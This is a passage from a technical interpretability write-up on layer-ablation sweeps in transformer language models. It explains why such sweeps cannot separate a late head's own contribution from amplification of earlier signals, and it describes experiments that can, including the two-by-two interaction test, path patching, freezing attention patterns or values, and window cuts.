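| 5 | 1 | 15% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 19% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 31% | About 0 | About 0 |
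| 8 | 2 | 35% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 42% | About 0, perhaps slightly more | About 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 50% | About 0, perhaps slightly more | About 0 |
| 11 | 6 | 65% | Large rise, possibly above 1 | About 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 88% | Above 1 | 0 by definition |

R should stay near 0 for the first ten cutoffs because all those runs remove every name mover and every backup. The earlier heads can still detect the repeated name, but this has little effect on the output until a later head uses it to choose a name. The curve therefore doesn't show the four classes of heads that work in sequence in layers 1 to 9. The S-inhibition heads could still raise R slightly at cutoffs 9 and 10, since Wang and colleagues found that they have a small direct effect in favour of the correct name once the name movers are gone.

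Removing only the three name movers from the whole model lowers the logit difference by just 5%, because other heads make up for the loss. The from-layer sweep never removes the name movers alone, since any cutoff that removes all of them also removes all the backups. Two of the backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the first name movers. Removing a name mover can't change their output, so they must write the same output in the intact model.

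The figures for U come from ablations inside the isolated circuit, with all other heads replaced by their averages. Removing both duplicate-token heads in layer 1 lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 1.05, or 40% of its starting value. Removing the third duplicate-token head lowered it to 0.60. By cutoff 5, the previous-token heads have also been ablated, so the induction heads lack the information they need. In the whole model, heads outside the circuit might preserve more of the score, but ablating all twelve heads in the first layer could also lower it further.

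The isolated circuit needs both ways of detecting the repeated name, although they might look redundant. Removing the three duplicate-token heads lowered the circuit's score of 2.62 by 2.02, and removing the four induction heads instead lowered it by 1.65. These losses add up to 3.67, more than the whole score, which couldn't happen if the two groups contributed independently.

The two sweeps would therefore place the circuit between layer 1 and about layer 10 or 11, which is nearly the whole model. An up-to-layer sweep at only the final position would narrow this range. The first circuit heads that work at that position are the S-inhibition heads, so U should drop at layers 8 and 9 instead of layers 1 to 5. The gap between the two drops would show that the model does necessary work at earlier tokens before the final position uses the result. It still wouldn't show that the induction heads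 depend on the previous-token heads.

### Why R can exceed 1

The prediction that R(12) exceeds 1 depends on negative head 11.10, in the last layer. Wang and colleagues found that removing this head's direct effect raises the logit difference considerably. Because no later head's output can change in response, the direct effect is also the total effect. The run at cutoff 12 removes 11.10 and two backup heads, which contribute little while the name movers work. Ablating the layer should therefore raise the score.

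How far it would rise is uncertain. In the isolated circuit, removing 11.10 raised the logit difference from 2.62 to 3.13, and removing both negative heads raised it to 4.07. If the 0.51 gain from removing 11.10 carried over to the whole model, which scores 3.56, R(12) would be about 1.14 before any loss from the missing backups. But the paper is inconsistent about the isolated circuit's score. An appendix gives 2.62, while the main text implies 3.10. With 3.10 as the baseline, R(12) would be only about 1.01.

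At cutoff 11, both negative heads are gone, but so are one name mover and six backups. The published numbers don't show which loss affects R more, so R could peak at either cutoff.

Overshoot on this task may not occur in other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a negative head in GPT-2 medium (layer 20 of 24) suppresses the repeated name instead of the correct one. This helps the model, so removing the head should lower the score. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports the same of negative heads in the Pythia models.

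### A count of components is a different curve

Half of the name circuit's heads lie before layer 10, where R should still be about 0. A plain count of heads would therefore put the middle of the circuit at layer 9, while the from-layer curve would rise after layer 10. Negative heads and name movers also add equally to the count, so it keeps rising in the last layers while R falls back to 1. The count shows where the components are, but not what they do or which of them depend on each other.

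For circuits found automatically, the count also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate a component's importance without ablating it, edge attribution patching and relevance patching. Both tended to pick components in later layers, but edge attribution patching picked more from the early layers. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined components on average, while the circuits edge attribution patching found for two different tasks shared 56%. Keeping only the top 1% of components instead of a larger share moved the circuits towards earlier layers in nearly every case.

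In Gemma 2 2B, the count carries little information about any particular task. The model has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. With the circuit size set to 10% of these components, the average circuit for the name task contained 22.2 MLP blocks and 1.8 heads. A circuit that includes nearly every MLP block has to spread almost evenly over the layers, so its cumulative count is close to a straight line. But the task depends on moving information between tokens, which only the heads can do.

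### Which orders a curve allows and excludes

The exclusions in this table apply to single prompts, not to averages over prompts, provided the replacement values do little general damage. A component is "indispensable" if the behaviour fails without it.

| Shape | Orders it allows | Orders it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| R jumps from 0 to 1 after layer c, and U drops from 1 to 0 at an earlier layer a | A chain from a to c with any number of stages between them, or separate components that the metric needs together | An indispensable component before a or after c; a complete copy of the mechanism on each side of any split |
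| R jumps after the same layer at which U drops | One layer that does all the necessary work of the ablated components | An indispensable component in any other layer |
| R reaches 1 at a shallower depth than the one at which U starts to fall | Two or more complete mechanisms at different depths | A single chain; any indispensable component among those ablated |
| R rises over several layers, and R(ℓ+1) + U(ℓ) stays at 1 | Parallel contributions in any of those layers | A strict chain with stages in different layers |
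| R rises in two steps with a plateau between them | Two parallel contributions, or a later stage that builds on a partial answer | A chain that gives no part of the answer until its last stage |
| R rises above 1 and then falls back | Late components that oppose the answer, whether or not they read the earlier ones | Every late layer adding to what the earlier layers achieve |

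## Why removing all later heads cannot tell contribution from amplification

Suppose that removing every head from layer 9 onward lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. The removed heads may have added 3 by computing something of their own, or they may have enlarged a signal that earlier heads had already written, which is downstream amplification. The from-layer sweep gives the same score in both cases, and adding the up-to-layer sweep doesn't necessarily distinguish them.

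### Two models with identical curves

A ten-layer toy model with three relevant heads is enough to prove this:

- Head H, in layer 2, supplies general input that A needs, such as the identity of the current token. It adds nothing to the logit difference itself.
- Head E, in layer 5, adds 1 to the logit difference.
- Head A, in layer 9, adds 3.

In model 1, A needs H but does not use E's output. In model 2, A needs H and writes three times whatever E has written, so it writes nothing if E is missing. Let h, e and a be 1 for a working head and 0 for an ablated one. The logit difference D is then

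Model 1: D = e + 3·h·a

Model 2: D = e + 3·h·e·a

Both models score 4 when intact and 0 when all heads are ablated. The table gives their scores in both sweeps.

| Sweep | Cutoff ℓ | Heads still working | D in model 1 | D in model 2 | Retained function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-layer | 1–2 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From-layer | 3–5 | H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From-layer | 6–9 | H, E | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
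| From-layer | 10 | H, E, A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Up-to-layer | 1 | H, E, A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Up-to-layer | 2–4 | E, A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Up-to-layer | 5–8 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up-to-layer | 9–10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are equal in every run, so no amount of extra prompts or better curve fitting could separate the models. Removing E alone does separate them: it leaves a score of 3 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. (This run is part of the two-by-two test, which removes E and A separately and together.)

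Three heads can be on or off in eight ways, and the two sweeps cover six of them. They leave out E working alone, where both models score 1, and H and A working without E, which is the only combination in which the models differ. No layer cutoff can produce that combination, because it removes the middle head and keeps the heads on both sides, so the sweeps give the same results for both models. In a real model with 12 layers, there are 4,096 ways to keep or remove the heads of whole layers, and the two sweeps cover 24 of them.

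The proof depends on H. Without a head like H, the up-to-layer runs at cutoffs 5 to 8 would remove E but leave A fully working, giving 3 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. But late heads in real models usually need something from the first few layers. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the predicted up-to-layer curve is already near 0 at layer 5, so the rest of the curve can't show which of the later heads depend on each other. An up-to-layer sweep at only the final position may do better, because it removes E but not H if H works at an earlier position while E and A work at the final one.

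The sum R(ℓ+1) + U(ℓ) doesn't help here either, because for a split between E and A it is 0.25 in both models. This value correctly indicates that the two sides of the split depend on each other, but it doesn't show that A depends only on H in model 1 and on both H and E in model 2.

The two models are also only the extremes. Suppose A gets a fraction k of its 3 from amplifying E and computes the rest independently:

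D = e + 3·h·a·(1 − k + k·e)

The two curves are the same for every value of k from 0 to 1, so they can't even put a limit on how much of A's effect is amplification. Removing E alone leaves 3·(1 − k), which does depend on k.

### Dependence between layers in real models

Model 2 is plausible. Frank (2026) reports in *How Alignment Routes* that removing an earlier head lowered the measured output of five of six later amplifying heads.

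Neighbouring layers appear to depend on each other routinely in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what consecutive layers write, over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

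Opposite outputs could still have a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues tested for direct dependence. They scaled one layer's output in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal strength. The next layer's opposition to that output increased almost linearly with its strength. At zero strength, some layers wrote in the direction of the missing output, which resembles the compensation seen in ablation experiments.

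The next layer doesn't oppose everything, though. Patrawala and colleagues approximated its response in Llama 3.1 8B by a linear function and looked at the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. The responses formed two groups. The next layer cancelled the signal almost completely in one group and amplified it by about half in the other. The approximation holds only for small changes, and the directions examined covered about 15% of the variance in a layer's output. The result is good evidence that layers correct and amplify at the same time, but not that a particular late head amplifies a particular answer.

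If the sweep removes both heads and MLPs, the last surviving layer's output reaches the unembedding without the correction it would normally get, so the score partly reflects content that the intact model would have erased one layer later. MLPs seem to make most of these corrections, so a sweep that removes only heads leaves much of the correction in place.

The true/false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues also found both kinds of response. Besides the 52 counterweights, 16 of the 81 later components were "relays", whose contribution rose and fell with the earlier signal. The researchers write a later component's contribution as own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the earlier signal. Head A has own = 3 and γ = 0 in model 1, and own = 0 and γ = 3 in model 2, so it contributes 3 in both at normal signal strength (λ = 1). Measuring γ requires changing the earlier signal while the later component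 still works, which the from-layer sweep never does.

### Changes in normalisation

Even if no later head amplifies anything, the drop in score at a cutoff combines what the removed heads contributed with two other effects. The cut also removes any heads that suppress the answer, which makes the drop smaller, and it changes the final normalisation.

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing components changes the length, and so rescales everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequence for a head in the last layer, where no later component can react. If S′ is the factor after the ablation, the logit of the correct token changes by

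Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take made-up values of 10 for the logit and 0.5 for the direct effect, and suppose that the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The head contributed 0.5, but almost 40% of the loss has disappeared without any other component doing anything.

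The stream usually gets shorter after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor fell on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest this is probably because components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement doesn't lengthen it again.

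For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. In this model, the heads and MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation could have caused the increase. A retained function above 1 therefore does not prove that the cut removed a suppressing head, at least under zero ablation.

A layer sweep removes far more than one head, so the distortion could be larger. If the cut at layer 9 in either toy model reduced S by 20%, E's contribution of 1 would grow to 1.25, and R(9) would be 0.31 instead of 0.25. The simplest remedy is to hold the normalisation factors at their values from the intact run, which Rushing and Nanda recommend to keep ablations closer to normal conditions. The factors before each remaining MLP should be held fixed too. Accuracy is less sensitive than the logit difference to the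 final factor, because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change which token ranks first.

A more drastic option is to use a model without normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers from every GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and the loss rose only slightly, by 0.03 for GPT-2 XL. In these models, a component's direct effect can be calculated exactly from its output. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output, did not become significantly more accurate. This suggests that the remaining nonlinear parts, attention and the MLPs, cause much of its error. The models are public, so someone could run a sweep on them, but the results would be evidence about a modified GPT-2.

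### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

A layer cutoff also changes which components can compensate for a loss. Researchers first saw this compensation, called self-repair, in the name circuit of GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over from the missing name movers. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, was responsible.

McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour in a 32-layer Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. For 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as an athlete's sport, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. They then measured how each later layer's direct effect on the top-ranked token changed.

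In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. Late MLPs, which lowered the score of the top-ranked token in the intact model, lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The ablated layer's direct effect tracked the compensation most closely at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. By that depth, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

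The choice of targets matters because a from-layer sweep over heads removes every later head that could compensate but keeps the later MLPs, which may do most of the compensating near the end of the model. Its scores therefore still include self-repair, and they aren't comparable with scores from removing one head in an otherwise intact model.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They tested Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the correct logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to enough to raise the logit above its original value.

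Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair besides heads that take over. One is normalisation, which made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They call this figure a rough indication, and elsewhere in the paper the 30% is a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. The other cause is a set of MLP neurons that work like the counterweights in the true/false experiments. They oppose a head in the intact model, and their opposition shrinks when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation for self-repair unlikely.

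*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the compensation in the name circuit more closely. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response did protect the behaviour. The backups kept about 80% of their increased importance when the normalisation factors were frozen, so normalisation was not the main cause of the increase.

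Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in an intact model are not always enough to find a backup. They construct an example with two heads that have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. One becomes important when another part of the model is missing, and the other never does. A from-layer sweep can't find a later backup either, since it removes the backup first.

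Ahmad and colleagues propose, at least for their true/false task, a single explanation: the ablation only releases opposition that was already there. The straight lines they fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths reasonably well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% from ordinary text, because they changed the signal in one or two neurons instead of removing a head, and such a change need not shorten the residual stream vector.

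The GPT-2 results fit this account fairly well. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. But a gradual average could hide abrupt changes on single prompts, and the linear response is well tested on only one task. Under either account, a late head writes something different when an earlier head is missing than it does in the intact model.

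### When amplification counts as part of the circuit

Some conclusions hold despite this ambiguity. In both toy models, the score reaches its full value only once A is working, so the from-layer sweep correctly shows that the function isn't complete before the end of layer 9, whether A computes its 3 or amplifies E. In the Llama-3 addition experiment, accuracy stayed the same without any attention from layer 17 onward, so the model needed no heads in those layers to compute the answer or amplify it. Inferring this from a plateau is wrong mainly when helpful and suppressing heads happen to cancel out.

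Whether an amplifier belongs to the circuit depends on the behaviour being studied, so the distinction between contribution and amplification can matter. If the wrong answer starts 2 logits ahead, E's 1 logit is not enough, and both toy models need A's 3 to give the right answer. If the two answers start level, E alone gives the right answer a two-choice probability of 73%, and A raises it to 98%. A is then part of the circuit if the behaviour is "answers with high confidence", but not if it is "prefers the right answer". The experimenter has to define the behaviour before running the sweep.

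Rushing and Nanda offer a similar defence of ablation in general. To find a circuit, researchers only need to know whether a component matters, not exactly how much. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair rarely hides them. They add that self-repair can be complete on narrow tasks, and that borderline components could be misclassified.

This defence works for deciding which heads belong to the circuit, but not for deciding where the answer comes from. "Three quarters of the function forms in layer 9" is a fair description of model 1, but in model 2 the same curve comes from a head that only multiplies what layer 5 wrote. The difference matters for predicting the effect of an intervention, because disabling E removes a quarter of model 1's score and all of model 2's.

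## Experiments that separate contribution from amplification

The two toy models differ only when head E is missing and head A still works. In that case, A keeps its 3 logits in model 1 but loses them in model 2. To find out which model describes a real circuit, an experimenter has to remove something in the middle of the network and leave the later layers running. Of the several methods that do this, the one that needs the least compute takes two runs over the prompts, and the most exact changes a single connection between two heads.

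### Direct logit attribution, before and after

Each head adds a vector to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector alone by the unembedding matrix shows how much the head adds to each token's logit, a calculation known as direct logit attribution. For a head with output f at the final position, the contribution is

Δ = W_U · f / S

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and S is the final normalisation factor. The entry for the correct token minus the entry for the wrong one is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference.

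In the intact toy models, A's direct contribution is 3 either way, so one measurement can't separate them. A second measurement, with an earlier head removed, can:

1. Run the intact model. Save S and the output of every later head, and compute each head's contribution.
2. Ablate the earlier head, run the prompts again, and compute the same contributions using the saved S.
3. Compare the two values for each later head.

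With E removed, A's contribution stays at 3 in model 1 and falls to 0 in model 2. If A only partly amplifies E, its contribution falls by 3k, where k is the fraction that comes from amplification. Contributions can also rise, which is the opposite of amplification. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, the contributions of the backup heads rose.

This test's main weakness is that it detects only what a head sends directly to the output. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the test can miss. The researchers studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, picks the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice exam questions. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. The researchers then measured the total effect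 of each of the 45 by replacing its output with the one it produced on another question.

The total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, or that the measurement itself caused the gap. A head in layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect because it passes information about the correct option to later heads that write the letter, so direct attribution alone would have badly underrated it.

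Lieberum and colleagues also labelled one group of late heads "amplification heads", hypothesizing that they strengthen information already in the residual stream. They based the label on the heads' late position and attention to the last few tokens. They did not report whether these heads write less when earlier heads are ablated, so the label is not evidence of amplification.

A head's weights also give some evidence about what it does. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) calculated which logits a head would write if it attended to a single token. Some heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", which means they compute something new, while a head that turns "Monday" into "Monday" only copies, as an amplifier might. This calculation needs no prompts, but it ignores almost everything that earlier layers add to the token, and it doesn't show when the head is active.

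### The two-by-two test

The two-by-two test scores the model with both parts working, with only the earlier part, with only the later part, and with neither. The interaction is

I = D(both) − D(earlier only) − D(later only) + D(neither)

With head H intact throughout, the toy models give:

| | Both | Only E | Only A | Neither | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

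The interaction is 0 for independent contributions, 3 for pure amplification, and 3k for a mixture of the two. Unlike direct attribution, the test also includes A's effects through other components.

The two parts can be bands of layers instead of single heads, and a finished from-layer sweep then already contains three of the four scores. Let the earlier part be layers p to q − 1 and the later part be everything from layer q onward. Then

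I = S_intact − S_window − S(q) + S(p)

where S(q) and S(p) come from the sweep, and S_window is the score with only layers p to q − 1 ablated. In the toy models, take p = 3 and q = 9. The sweep gives S(9) = 1 and S(3) = 0, and the one new run leaves a score of 3 in model 1 and 0 in model 2.

A negative interaction means that the parts can substitute for each other. If a model has two complete copies of a mechanism and either is enough for a score of 1, the interaction I is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In an average over prompts, redundancy on some prompts can cancel dependence on others, so the experimenter should compute I for each prompt before averaging.

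A positive interaction shows dependence, and amplification is only one kind. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads in layers 8 and 9. The predicted from-layer scores at cutoffs 8 and 10 are both near 0, so the interaction would be about as large as the loss from cutting layers 8 and 9. But the S-inhibition signal determines where the name movers attend; it isn't an answer that they enlarge. A first way to tell the two cases apart is to measure the score with only the earlier part working. In the toy models, E alone produces 1 logit of the answer, whereas S-inhibition heads alone produce almost none.

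The test can also show an interaction where there is none. If the metric is accuracy and the model needs two independent heads to get the answer right, the interaction I is 1. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this problem. Changes in normalisation can also create a false interaction, so all four runs should use the intact model's normalisation factors and the same replacement values.

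### Can mathematics replace the four runs?

A mathematical bound on the interaction would make some of these runs unnecessary. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, works towards one. For edits to two different layers, Khemais shows that

I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂

where H(t₁, t₂) is the logit difference when the first edit has strength t₁ and the second has strength t₂. The identity is exact, but it follows from basic calculus for any smooth function and gives no information about the size of I. For that, one needs a limit on how much a change in the earlier layer can grow on its way to the later one.

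Khemais derives such a limit for one attention head responding to a change at one earlier token. No measured response exceeded it at the 12 sites checked in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The limit was 12 to 111 times the measured response, and a version computed from the weights alone was typically about 170,000 times too large.

Several steps towards a usable bound are missing:

- Khemais did not test the limit for a chain of layers, which would multiply the single-layer limits together. The paper calls it "unverified and likely loose", and after a few layers it could be too large to be useful.
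- The cross-layer interaction itself therefore has no numerical bound.
- Interactions between a head and the MLP in its own layer have a bound only if that layer feeds the output directly. The paper's conclusion calls these terms "fully accounted for", but its own discussion restricts this to special cases.

The paper's measurements are more useful than its bounds. In five small transformers trained for the purpose, the median cross-layer interaction was 0.59 logits. The median total deviation from the prediction that treats components as independent was only 0.30, because interactions within layers and between layers partly cancelled. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais measured the interaction between one head and one MLP on three examples of the name task and found that it was 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of their separate effects. Three examples with zero ablation are weak evidence about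 typical sizes, but 33% is too large to ignore, so experimenters still have to do the four runs.

### Freezing patterns or values

A later attention head can depend on an earlier one in two ways. Its attention pattern determines which positions it reads, and its values are the content it copies from them. An earlier head can affect either. Freezing tests them separately:

1. Run the intact model and save the later heads' attention patterns and values.
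2. Ablate the earlier heads and run again, with the later heads forced to use the saved patterns. Any loss has to come through the values or through another route. This is pattern-preserving ablation.
3. Ablate the same heads, but force the later heads to use the saved values instead. This is value-preserving ablation.

Singh and colleagues applied both versions to their two-layer image-labelling model, which has eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The intact model is 99.99% accurate. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, and guessing between the two labels in the context would give 50%. Three layer 1 heads looked like previous-token heads, based on their attention patterns.

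| Layer 1 heads ablated | Accuracy with layer 2 patterns held | Accuracy with layer 2 values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads affect almost only where layer 2 attends, as the standard account of induction predicts. The other five heads affect almost only what layer 2 copies, a role the standard account doesn't include. Removing heads alone would not have revealed this difference between the two groups. Accuracy barely fell when both the attention patterns and the values were held fixed, so the direct route from layer 1 to the output can't explain these results.

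When attention patterns are held fixed, removing all eight heads leaves accuracy higher than removing only five. The previous-token heads may interfere with the values once the other heads are gone. Singh and colleagues suspected such interference when they found that some layer 2 heads, tested alone, did better without the previous-token heads.

In the toy models, freezing a head's attention patterns or values can show what kind of dependence the two-by-two test has found. A head that amplifies a signal normally has to read it as part of its values. If A amplifies E's signal, removing E with A's patterns frozen should eliminate A's contribution, while removing E with A's values frozen should leave it intact. The opposite result means that E determines where A attends.

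Redundancy can hide connections here as well. When Singh and colleagues removed one layer 1 head at a time, only one of the previous-token heads had a strong effect. They then kept a single head in each layer, with the values held fixed. The best pair alone reached 90% accuracy, and each previous-token head could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

Freezing is harder to interpret in deeper models. MLPs between the two heads can carry the signal, and the experimenter has to decide whether to freeze them too. Freezing may also combine intact attention patterns with altered values in a way that never occurs in normal operation. Freezing every later head prevents any of them from compensating by changing their patterns. It is therefore better to freeze only the suspected heads first, then all later heads, and compare the results.

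### Path patching

Path patching changes what one component receives from one other component. To test the connection from E to A, the experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with a different answer, and saves E's output on both. In a third run, on the original prompt, only A's input changes:

x′ = x − E(original) + E(second)

Here x is the residual stream that A reads, before normalisation. The substitution works because the stream is a sum of earlier outputs. It leaves E's effect on the output and on all other heads unchanged. Replacing E(second) with a mean or zero removes the signal instead of exchanging it.

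Removing the signal from E to A in the toy models leaves the score at 4 in model 1 and lowers it to 1 in model 2. Ablating E entirely would leave scores of 3 and 0, which combine the loss of E's own logit with the loss of A's response.

The substitution can also apply to only the later head's queries, keys or values. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues traced the influence of the layer 24 head to the queries of the heads that write the correct letter. Its large indirect effect therefore comes mostly from changing where those heads attend, rather than from writing a letter that they amplify.

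Large models have too many connections to test each one with path patching. Chinchilla's 5,120 heads have almost 13 million connections between heads in different layers, even before counting token positions separately, so the candidates have to be chosen using tests that take less compute. Testing a direct connection also misses signals that pass through intermediate components. If the two-by-two interaction is 3 but removing the direct connection has an effect of only 1, the remaining dependence probably runs through other heads or MLPs.

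The direction of a patch also affects what it can show. Lieberum and colleagues inserted the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, and recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. They point out that this kind of test finds a cross-section of the circuit. The inserted outputs already contain the results of earlier heads, so the 45 components can be enough to recover performance without having computed the answer themselves.

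### Influence between whole layers

If there are no candidate heads yet, the experimenter can start by looking for layers that depend on each other. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how much each later layer's output changed. If c(l) is what layer l adds to the stream in the intact model and c′(l) is what it adds after the skip, the influence on layer l is

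‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts because a later layer may need an earlier one only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but still affected the model's predictions about as strongly. The second-half layers therefore seem to do important work mostly independently of each other, like E and A in model 1. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had hardly any effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

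Second-half layers also tended to write in the direction that the residual stream already pointed, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as strengthening existing features. Similar directions suggest amplification but don't prove it, since both heads in model 1 push towards the same answer and neither amplifies the other. Given the skipping results, any amplification in the second half probably acts mostly on signals from the first half.

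Skipping a layer can affect a later one through the layers between them. To remove these indirect effects, Csordás and colleagues ran a local version of the experiment that subtracts the earlier layer's output from one later layer's input without passing the change on. A few pairs of layers stood out, not all of them close together. These pairs would be good places to start path patching.

The main experiments used only ten maths word problems. Taking the maximum exaggerates the typical influence, and the measure counts any change in a layer's output, whether or not it concerns the answer. The measure is useful for choosing layers to test, but it can't show that a late layer amplifies a particular behaviour.

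### Single-layer and short-window cuts

A function can be spread across so many heads that ablating any one of them has little effect. A window cut instead ablates a few consecutive layers, or blocks one kind of attention in them, and leaves the other layers intact. Sliding the window through the model shows where the cut does the most damage, and single-layer cuts then show how the effect is distributed within the most damaging window.

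*Deneb-Vritra* compares such cuts with head ablation in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token placed before it. The researchers paired the names with the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name, which they call the name shortcut. They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, counting from 0.

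The table gives the shortcut rate on two question types that were not used to select heads. Accuracy is for all question types, with the names in their original places.

| Intervention | Shortcut rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker-to-name attention blocked in four layers | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 highest-ranked heads ablated | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| 20 highest-ranked heads ablated | 65.0% | 87.2% |
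| 40 highest-ranked heads ablated | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| 80 highest-ranked heads ablated | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads ablated, mean of five sets | 66.8% | 85.2% |

The paper states that a four-layer cut "did far more than any set of heads we tried". This is clearly true for the sets of up to 20 heads. The 80-head set lowered the shortcut rate by 46 percentage points, not far below the four-layer cut's 56, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by more than half. The main advantage of the four-layer cut over large sets of heads is therefore that it does less damage to accuracy.

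Blocking one kind of connection is this precise because the heads still attend to everything else. In the same four layers, the markers also attend to the descriptions, and blocking that attention instead raised the shortcut rate to 90.6%. Ablating a whole head can remove both signals at once. The ranking may also have missed important heads, because it scored each head by the effect of ablating it alone, which underrates redundant heads.

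Which layer looked most important depended on the intervention. Blocking marker-to-name attention one layer at a time had its largest effect in layer 16, while ablating all the heads in a layer lowered the shortcut rate most in layer 12. Layer 16 contains both heads that promote the name and heads that suppress it, so the effects of removing them together may largely cancel out.

Two other results support the location identified with the window cut. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options in any four-layer window changed the shortcut rate by less than 6 points. The researchers also copied the markers' residual streams from runs with the original names into runs with the swapped names. Copying them before layer 13 restored less than 5% of the lost margin in favour of the correct description, but copying them at layer 16 restored 70% to 90%, depending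 on the question type. By layer 16, then, the markers had received most of the information from the names.

A window that is too short leaves redundant layers in place, and one that is too long combines separate stages. On the full sample, blocking layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut rate by about 10 points less than the four-layer cut did. The results cover one architecture and synthetic questions. They show where the markers read the names, but not whether later layers amplify what the markers have read. Testing for amplification requires putting the window score into the two-by-two formula.

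### From a finished sweep to the next test

Suppose both sweeps are complete, with controls and curves for single prompts.

1. If the from-layer curve rises late and it's unclear whether the late layers need the earlier ones, choose q at the start of the late rise and p at the start of the suspected earlier part. Ablate layers p to q − 1 and compute I from the logit differences, with the normalisation factors held fixed.
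2. If I is near 0 on single prompts, treat the two parts as separate contributions. If it is clearly negative, suspect redundancy or self-repair, and use direct logit attribution before and after the cut to find the later heads whose contributions rise.
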